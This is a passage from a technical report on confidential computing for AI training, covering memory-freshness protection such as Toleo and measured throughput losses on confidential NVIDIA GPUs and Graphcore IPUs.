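This position is consistent with what the CPU vendors promise but conflicts with NVIDIA's goals. In the white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur aim to protect against basic physical attacks, such as interposers on PCIe and DDR memory, and against rollback and replay attacks. But they leave the protection of the CPU's memory to the CPU vendors, who exclude these attacks. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's document could easily expect more protection than the whole system provides.

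How much the exclusion matters depends on whom the customer distrusts. TDX and SEV-SNP are designed to protect against other tenants, compromised hypervisors and remote administrators. But a cloud provider that wants a customer's model has physical access to the servers and can install an interposer at any time.

Encrypting with version numbers would prevent the dictionary attack, because each write would produce new ciphertext even when the data stayed the same. An attacker who can also drop writes to memory, as De Meulemeester and colleagues did in DDRop, could still make the processor accept old data, and detecting this requires freshness protection.

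### Restoring freshness to terabytes of memory

Dong and colleagues propose Toleo, which restores freshness without an integrity tree. The data and MACs stay in ordinary DRAM, but the version numbers move to a separate, trusted memory device. This device has its control logic and DRAM in one package and connects to the processors through CXL, a fast link for attaching extra memory. The connection is encrypted and protected against replay. Since an attacker cannot alter the version numbers inside the package or on the link, the processors don't need a tree to verify them.

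The proposed device holds 168 GB and serves a rack of four servers, each with 128 processor cores. The servers have 3 TB of memory each and share another 16 TB, for a total of 28 TB. Intel's 56-bit version numbers would take up about 3 TB of trusted storage for this much memory, so Dong and colleagues shrink them in two ways.

Neighbouring cache lines often have the same version number or nearly the same one, so Toleo stores the numbers for each 4 KB page in one of three formats, depending on how much they vary. The most compact format takes 12 bytes per page, about 38 times less than storing a full number for every line. The processor can keep these 12 bytes next to the page's address translation, which it has to look up anyway. It finds the version number on the chip 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% in designs with a tree.

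Toleo also stores only the lower 27 bits of each 64-bit version number in the trusted device. The full number needs 64 bits because counter-mode encryption must never reuse one, but detecting a replay takes fewer bits as long as the attacker cannot tell when a number repeats. Toleo therefore randomises the 27 bits and keeps them secret. If they behave like random numbers, an old copy of a line passes the check about once in 134 million attempts. One failed check destroys the enclave's data and shuts the processor down, so an attacker cannot keep trying.

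Together, these methods reduce the trusted storage to 1/240 of the protected data, or about 120 GB for the whole rack. Dong and colleagues tested genomics, graph, database and generative AI programs, and estimate that guaranteeing freshness slows them by about 2%, on top of the slowdown from encryption and MACs. The design should suit offloaded training, because Adam updates every line of a weight array exactly once per step, so most pages would stay in the 12-byte format.

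Toleo's security, like that of NVIDIA's HBM, depends on the assumption that nobody can tamper with memory inside a package. In Toleo, this assumption covers a small device that stores version numbers, while the 28 TB of data stays in ordinary DRAM. Toleo requires changes to the processors' memory controllers and address-translation hardware, so a cloud provider could not add it to existing TDX or SEV-SNP servers. It also leaves the addresses of ordinary data visible on the memory bus, so an attacker could still see which embedding rows a training run reads.

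## How much training throughput is lost on real hardware?

In published measurements, training a full model on eight confidential NVIDIA GPUs in one server loses between 10% and 21% of throughput. Fine-tuning with small adapters loses about 30%. The slowdown occurs when data, commands or gradients move between chips, so the size of each transfer matters more than the size of a protected memory block. These GPUs don't encrypt their own memory, so none of the loss comes from version numbers or integrity trees on the GPU.

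### What crosses between the chips

The driver sends a batch to a confidential GPU by encrypting it with AES-GCM on a CPU core and passing it through a bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid, of the firm Confidential.ai, traced calls to the encryption library while a GPU sent 8.25 GiB to the CPU. They counted 17,505 calls of about 517 KB each, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. If each call checks one MAC, that MAC covers about 8,000 times as much data as one for a 64-byte line, and its share of the traffic is negligible.

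The driver also encrypts the command that launches each kernel (a matrix multiplication, for example), and one training step can launch thousands of kernels. Gradients and intermediate results travel between GPUs over NVLink, which Blackwell GPUs encrypt but Hopper GPUs do not.

### Why small transfers are slow

Asad and Grunseid measured transfers of different sizes over PCIe with one protected B200. The last column below follows from the other two.

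| Transfer size | Rate | Time per transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | 32 µs |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 35 µs |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | 53 µs |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 145 µs |
| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s | 1.8 ms |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 7.0 ms |

A simple formula fits these times closely:

transfer time ≈ 31 µs + size / (9.7 GB/s)

A 64 KB transfer takes hardly longer than a 4 KB one, because the fixed 31 µs delay accounts for most of the time in both. At about 300 KB, the fixed delay equals the time spent moving data, so the transfer runs at half the top speed. Asad and Grunseid report that setting up the cipher takes only 3 to 6 µs. The rest of the delay probably comes from issuing the copy command and waiting for it to finish, and some of it would exist without protection.

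Each GPU's top transfer speed depends on a single CPU core, because NVIDIA's software runs each GPU's secure session on one thread. One core can encrypt about 13.9 GB/s. Using more threads does not help, since transfers to the GPU ran at 10.2 GB/s with one thread or four, and at 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. But a server with eight GPUs has eight sessions, so it can use eight cores at once.

### Moving 14 GB of gradients to the CPU

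A model with 7 billion parameters has 14 GB of 16-bit gradients. If the optimizer runs on the CPU, the GPU has to send all of them to it at every step. Asad and Grunseid measured an unprotected rate of 51.6 GB/s from the CPU to the GPU. If the rate is the same in the other direction, the transfer takes 0.27 seconds.

They report two different rates for protected transfers, about 10 GB/s in the test of transfer sizes and 3.5 GB/s in a separate comparison, without explaining the difference. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) provides a likely explanation. Verma and Drean, who work at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in TEEs, tested two kinds of CPU memory on a B300. Pinned memory, which the operating system locks in place so that a device can read it directly, is normally faster. With protection on, its rate fell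 from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s. Pageable memory fell only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s, so it became the faster of the two.

Asad and Grunseid's unprotected 51.6 GB/s is far too fast for pageable memory, so that comparison almost certainly used pinned memory. That puts the 3.5 GB/s near the bottom of Verma and Drean's range for pinned memory. The 10 GB/s is either near the top of that range or a result for pageable memory. The 3.5 GB/s also came from a set of measurements on four GPUs, while the 10 GB/s test used a single GPU. For planning, 10 GB/s is a reasonable estimate for large transfers, though badly matched software might get only 3.5 GB/s.

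| How the 14 GB moves | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, pinned memory | 51.6 GB/s | 0.27 s |
| Protected, pageable memory on a B300 | 15.0 GB/s | 0.93 s |
| Protected, large transfers on a B200 | 10 GB/s | 1.4 s |
| Protected, slower B200 test | 3.5 GB/s | 4.0 s |
| Protected, in 64 KB pieces | 1.86 GB/s | 7.5 s |
| Protected, in 4 KB pieces | 0.13 GB/s | 108 s |

On the hypothetical accelerator used earlier, which performs 300 trillion operations per second, the forward and backward passes for 8,192 tokens would take about 1.15 seconds. An unprotected transfer easily fits within that time. At 10 GB/s, the transfer takes longer than the computation, and the new weights still have to be sent back. A larger batch would help because it adds computation without adding gradient data. Using more GPUs would also help. If each of eight GPUs sent an eighth of the gradients through its own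 session, the transfer would take about 0.18 seconds.

These times also hold only if the transfer can overlap with computation. In confidential mode, a copy that should run in the background can block the CPU thread that requested it. Asad and Grunseid saw this when running a small language model. The GPU had to wait after every token, and throughput fell by 34% to 39%. Moving the copy to a separate thread almost eliminated the loss on another model. Offloaded training would probably need the same change.

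In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) made an inference server swap models in and out of GPU memory. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31% to 41%. They attribute most of this loss to encrypting and decrypting the models as they load. Training that keeps its weights and optimizer state on the GPU avoids the overhead of these repeated bulk transfers, since only the batches cross PCIe.

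### The delay at each kernel launch

On a B200, protection added about 12 µs to each kernel launch, raising the time from 3.45 to 15.7 µs. Asad and Grunseid found that it added more, about 31 µs per launch, when all eight GPUs were in one confidential virtual machine. Verma and Drean measured a similar increase on the B300, from 7.4 to 26 µs, while protection roughly doubled launch times on Hopper. They traced most of the delay to work that happens before encryption, but could not explain why the delay jumps when a Blackwell machine uses more than one GPU.

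The CPU normally launches kernels in advance, so a slow launch matters only if the GPU runs out of work before the next command arrives. The large matrix multiplication in the earlier example took 0.92 ms, about 30 times as long as the slowest launch, so the CPU has plenty of time to launch the next kernel. A kernel that adds two small tensors may finish in 5 µs, and a series of such kernels would leave the GPU idle most of the time.

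If a training step has 10,000 launches and the GPU waits an extra 31 µs for each, the step takes 0.31 seconds longer. That is about 2% of a 14-second step but 31% of a one-second step.

Programs can avoid most of these delays with CUDA graphs, which record a fixed sequence of kernels and launch the whole sequence with one command. Asad and Grunseid tried this on a test program with about 181 launches per step. Protection made each step 2.41 times as long with separate launches, but only 1.04 times as long with a graph. The extra time without a graph is about 20 µs per launch, so the 12 µs measured for a single launch seems too low in practice. CUDA graphs suit training steps whose tensors always have the same shapes. Text of varying length would need padding or several graphs.

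### Training on eight GPUs

Asad and Grunseid trained two models on a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each configuration on the same hardware with and without protection, switching only the GPUs' confidential mode and Intel TDX on or off. The comparison therefore includes the overhead of encrypting the CPU's memory.

Verma and Drean fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s (Hopper GPUs) and Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s (Blackwell GPUs). They made one run per mode and took the median throughput, typically over 80 to 100 steps.

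| Training run | GPUs | Step time, relative to no protection | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41B dense model, bfloat16 | 8 B200 | 1.13 | 12% |
| 41B dense model, FP8 | 8 B200 | 1.24 | 19% |
| 43B mixture-of-experts model | 8 B200 | 1.11 | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200 | 1.48 | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300 | 1.27 | 21% |
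| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300 | 1.42 | 30% |

For the dense model in bfloat16, each step took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 seconds without. Asad and Grunseid found that matrix multiplication and GPU memory ran at full speed, and that protection reserved only 700 MB of the GPU's 183 GB of usable memory.

LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so the GPU can skip the gradients of those weights and save about a third of the arithmetic. Verma and Drean suggest that the step still needs much of the same coordination, so the overhead becomes a larger share of the time. Their figures roughly support this. If protection added the same number of seconds to a step with a third less computation, the relative step time would be about 1.33 for Gemma and 1.40 for Llama. The measured values were 1.48 and 1.42. LoRA also adds small matrix multiplications, each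 of which needs launches.

It is less clear why full training lost 18% to 21% of its throughput in Verma and Drean's tests and only 10% to 12% in Asad and Grunseid's bfloat16 and mixture-of-experts runs. The two groups used different training software, models and batches. The Llama runs used SQuAD, a dataset of short passages and questions, so the GPUs may have had less computation per step to overlap with the delays.

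Measurement errors can also be large. Asad and Grunseid once recorded a 16% loss on a workload whose actual loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. After that, they rebooted the machine before every run. Confidential mode also disables the GPU's usual timers to prevent timing leaks. Software that times several versions of a kernel and picks the fastest can then pick a slow one, which adds a loss unrelated to encryption.

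Inference results are a poor guide to training. NVIDIA reports throughput losses of 1% to 7.5% for inference on the B300, using software adapted to confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on a single H100. Those gaps are percentages of the protected throughput. As percentages of the unprotected throughput, the losses are 15% and 17.5%. Most of the variation across these results comes from differences in software. GPUs also exchange far more data in training than in inference.

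### How much of the loss comes from encrypted links?

Encrypted communication between GPUs seems to explain only part of the lost training throughput in Asad and Grunseid's figures, although they attribute all of it to this cause.

With link encryption on, the rate of an all-reduce among four B200s fell from 185 to 156 GB/s. This 16% drop (the paper reports 10%) makes each all-reduce take 1.19 times as long. It would lengthen the dense model's step by 13% on its own only if the GPUs spent about 70% of the unprotected step waiting for communication. That share is possible when eight GPUs split every layer, but it seems high.

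The FP8 result is harder to explain by encrypted traffic. FP8 stores numbers in 8 bits to speed up matrix multiplication. Without protection, a training step took 14.5 seconds in FP8 and 13.95 in bfloat16. Protection added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step and only 1.85 to the bfloat16 step, although the GPUs exchanged the same amount of data in both. Asad and Grunseid argue that encryption takes a larger share of the FP8 step because that step is shorter, which contradicts these timings. FP8 training needs many small extra operations to rescale numbers, so slow launches and small exchanges probably account for much of the difference.

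Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic, but training all of Gemma's weights on it still lost 18% of throughput. Verma and Drean found that each exchange between GPUs took an extra 9 to 13 µs on Hopper and 10 to 15 µs on Blackwell, so encryption cannot be the main cause of this delay. They suspect extra work in NVIDIA's closed firmware. Large transfers kept 94% of their bandwidth on Hopper and 89% on Blackwell.

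The fixed delay matters most for small exchanges. At the all-reduce rates above, a 12 µs delay adds as much time as the lower bandwidth does for an exchange of about 12 MB. Splitting a layer across GPUs often produces larger exchanges. For 8,192 tokens with 8,192 16-bit numbers each, one all-reduce covers 134 MB, and the lower bandwidth adds about ten times as much time as the fixed delay.

Blackwell's confidential mode also disables a feature that lets the NVLink switches add up gradients. The switches are outside the trusted hardware and receive only ciphertext, so they can't do the addition. The GPUs instead pass data around a ring or a tree. In a ring of eight, each GPU sends 1.75 times the size of the gradient, compared with about once its size when the switches do the addition. Hopper's multi-GPU mode treats the switches as trusted hardware, so it keeps the feature. Some of Blackwell's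 throughput loss therefore comes from its stricter security, even if the encryption engines run at nearly full speed.

### The study that found an 80-fold slowdown

Lee and colleagues found far larger losses in the data-parallel training study cited in the first section. Training steps took 8.68 times as long on average with four GPUs and 16 times as long with eight. With eight GPUs, steps for GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, took 81.8 times as long.

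The main reason for the difference is that Lee and colleagues did not measure NVIDIA's link encryption. They wrote their own GPU programs to encrypt and decrypt the gradients with AES-GCM, because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver for several confidential GPUs in one virtual machine. When they compared these programs with a real confidential H100, training times were within 16% of the real ones for the image classifier ResNet-50 and within 13% for ResNet-101. Those for language models differed by 1.3% on average. But this comparison used only one GPU, so it involved no gradient exchange between GPUs.

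#### Effect of the number of GPUs

At each of the 2(n−1) hops in a ring all-reduce, a GPU encrypts one chunk and decrypts another. Each GPU therefore performs 4 operations per all-reduce with two GPUs, 12 with four and 28 with eight. Training frameworks divide the gradients into buckets and start an all-reduce whenever one is full, so that communication can begin during the backward pass. With four GPUs, GPT2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per step, or 1,704 cryptographic operations per GPU, while ResNet-50 needed five, or 60 operations.

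Lee and colleagues found that the encryption overhead tripled between two GPUs and four, in line with the number of operations. The encrypted data each GPU sends grows only from the equivalent of one whole gradient to 1.5, because the chunks get smaller as the ring gets larger. Most of the overhead must therefore have been a fixed amount per operation.

That fixed delay was very long. ResNet-50 took about 200 ms per step on two unprotected GPUs and 1.97 times as long with protection. Subtracting the time the CPU spent encrypting images leaves about 160 ms of added time for 20 operations, or roughly 8 ms each. On real hardware, Verma and Drean measured an extra delay of 10 to 15 µs for a whole exchange.

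GPT2-XL also had a batch size of one on each GPU, which left very little computation to overlap with communication. The 80-fold slowdown is therefore not a realistic estimate for current GPUs, but it shows how badly a fixed overhead per transfer can slow software that makes many small transfers.

#### Effect of the bucket size

Larger buckets mean fewer all-reduces. Lee and colleagues tested this with GPT2-XL on two GPUs. The last column is the product of the two before it, scaled so that the default is 100.

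| Data per all-reduce | All-reduces per step | Relative cost of each | Relative total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 MB (default) | 145 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 36 |
| 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 22 |
| 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 10 |
| 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 15 |

Nearly tripling the amount of data increased the time for each all-reduce by only 8%. The best setting reduced total encryption overhead by 90%. GPT2-XL then took 1.62 times as long as without protection on two GPUs and about 3 times as long on four. The exact optimum is doubtful, because nine all-reduces of 430 MB cover only 3.9 GB, while the other rows cover 6.0 to 6.9 GB. The four-GPU figures are also inconsistent. Reducing a 41.6-fold slowdown by the reported factor of 7.31 would leave a 5.7-fold slowdown, not a threefold one.

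Even on real hardware, larger buckets delay the first all-reduce, which cannot start until its bucket is full, so less of the communication overlaps with the backward pass. If the extra delay were only 10 to 15 µs per all-reduce, 145 all-reduces would add about 2 ms per step, and there would be little reason to use 430 MB buckets.

Lee and colleagues also tried fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the rest when needed. It slowed GPT2-XL by just 21% on two GPUs. They attribute the small slowdown to the smaller amount of data in each exchange, but the number of exchanges probably matters more, since this method needed only five collectives per step. Switching from a ring to a tree lengthened the run time by a factor of 1.81, because GPUs in the middle of the tree had to decrypt data from two others before passing on the sum.

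Lee and colleagues also describe remedies for transfers from the CPU. The data owner could share a key with the GPU, so the CPU would not have to decrypt and re-encrypt the training data. The GPU could also check several parts of a message in parallel, or begin decrypting before the check finishes.

### Graphcore's encryption engines

Small transfers don't have to be slow. In *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022) built encryption into the GC200 IPU, an accelerator with 1,472 cores and about 900 MB of on-chip memory. The tested models fitted in that memory, so there was no accelerator DRAM to protect.

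Four AES-GCM engines between the cores and the PCIe link can together encrypt and decrypt at the link's full speed. They process data in frames of at most 1 kB, including a 16-byte number that must never repeat and a 16-byte MAC, which together take up about 3% of a full frame. By contrast, separate 1 kB transfers on a protected B200 would run at only about 0.03 GB/s, according to the formula above. NVIDIA's small transfers are therefore slow because of the software and commands around each one, not because AES-GCM needs large blocks.

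Graphcore's compiler numbers each frame by its data stream and its position in that stream, much as the kernel supplies version numbers in MGX. The receiving core checks each number against the expected one, so an attacker cannot reorder or replay frames. The CPU never holds the keys, so the design does not need a CPU TEE. The additions take up less than 1% of the chip.

Protection added 3% to the time needed to train the image classifier ResNet-110 for 64 passes over a small dataset, raising it from 1,089 seconds to 1,123. It added 58% for ResNet-20, the smallest model. Nearly all the extra time in these tests went into loading keys into the engines, which Vaswani and colleagues attribute to unfinished firmware. Loading keys would add little to the total time of a run lasting days. Encrypted transfers accounted for only 1.3% of the overhead, or less than half a second of ResNet-110's extra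 34 seconds.

The result is limited evidence about large models. Vaswani and colleagues used one IPU on a development board at a reduced speed of 900 MHz, which gave the link more time to keep up, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. The prototype did not encrypt links between IPUs, so the result includes nothing equivalent to the all-reduce overhead on NVIDIA's GPUs.

### Training across several servers

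All of these measurements used at most eight accelerators in one server. Asad and Grunseid did not test transfers between servers, and Lee and colleagues only predict that the CPU's encryption would become the main bottleneck across servers.

In an ordinary cluster, a network card can read gradients directly from GPU memory, which NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go from the GPU to its CPU through a bounce buffer, across the network to the other server's CPU, and through another bounce buffer to that server's GPU. If the network is untrusted, the first CPU must also decrypt the data and re-encrypt it for the second CPU, which then decrypts it and re-encrypts it for its own GPU.

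A rough estimate for two servers uses the same 14 GB of gradients. The eight GPUs in each server first add up their gradients over NVLink, which leaves each GPU with a 1.75 GB share to combine with its counterpart in the other server. With a 400-gigabit network card for every GPU, the unprotected exchange takes at least 0.035 seconds. Through bounce buffers at 10 GB/s, it takes at least 0.18 seconds, or 0.35 seconds if one CPU core has to handle both directions. At 3.5 GB/s, it takes at least 0.5 seconds. A long backward pass could hide some of this time, but only if the copies run in the background.

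Larger groups of GPUs with encrypted links would avoid some of these transfers. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack connects 72 GPUs, and VentureBeat lists 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth for each, twice that of the Blackwell rack. Gradients exchanged within the rack would not need to pass through a CPU. Training runs across several racks would still depend on the network.

#### Removing the bounce buffer

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is the standard for giving devices direct access to a confidential virtual machine's memory. The virtual machine verifies a device's identity and settings before granting access.

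If the hardware encryption keeps up with the PCIe link, moving the 14 GB of gradients should again take about 0.27 seconds. Asad and Grunseid expect direct transfers between the network and the GPU to work if the network card also supports TDISP. The standard would not restore the NVLink switches' ability to add up gradients, and it does not by itself remove the delay at each exchange between GPUs.

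Every part of the path has to support the new method. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them, and describe TDISP as an option for Blackwell but not for Hopper. The operating system has to support it too. Linux kernel 6.19 added link encryption for AMD processors, but only the outline of TDISP. In February, Kardashevskiy (2026, *PCI/TSM*) proposed code that lets a virtual machine lock a device's settings and accept the device, but left direct access to private memory for a later phase. A month later, Intel's link encryption code was under review as a set of 31 patches submitted by Xu (2026, *PCI/TSM*). In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid, and separately Verma and Drean, were still measuring systems that used bounce buffers.
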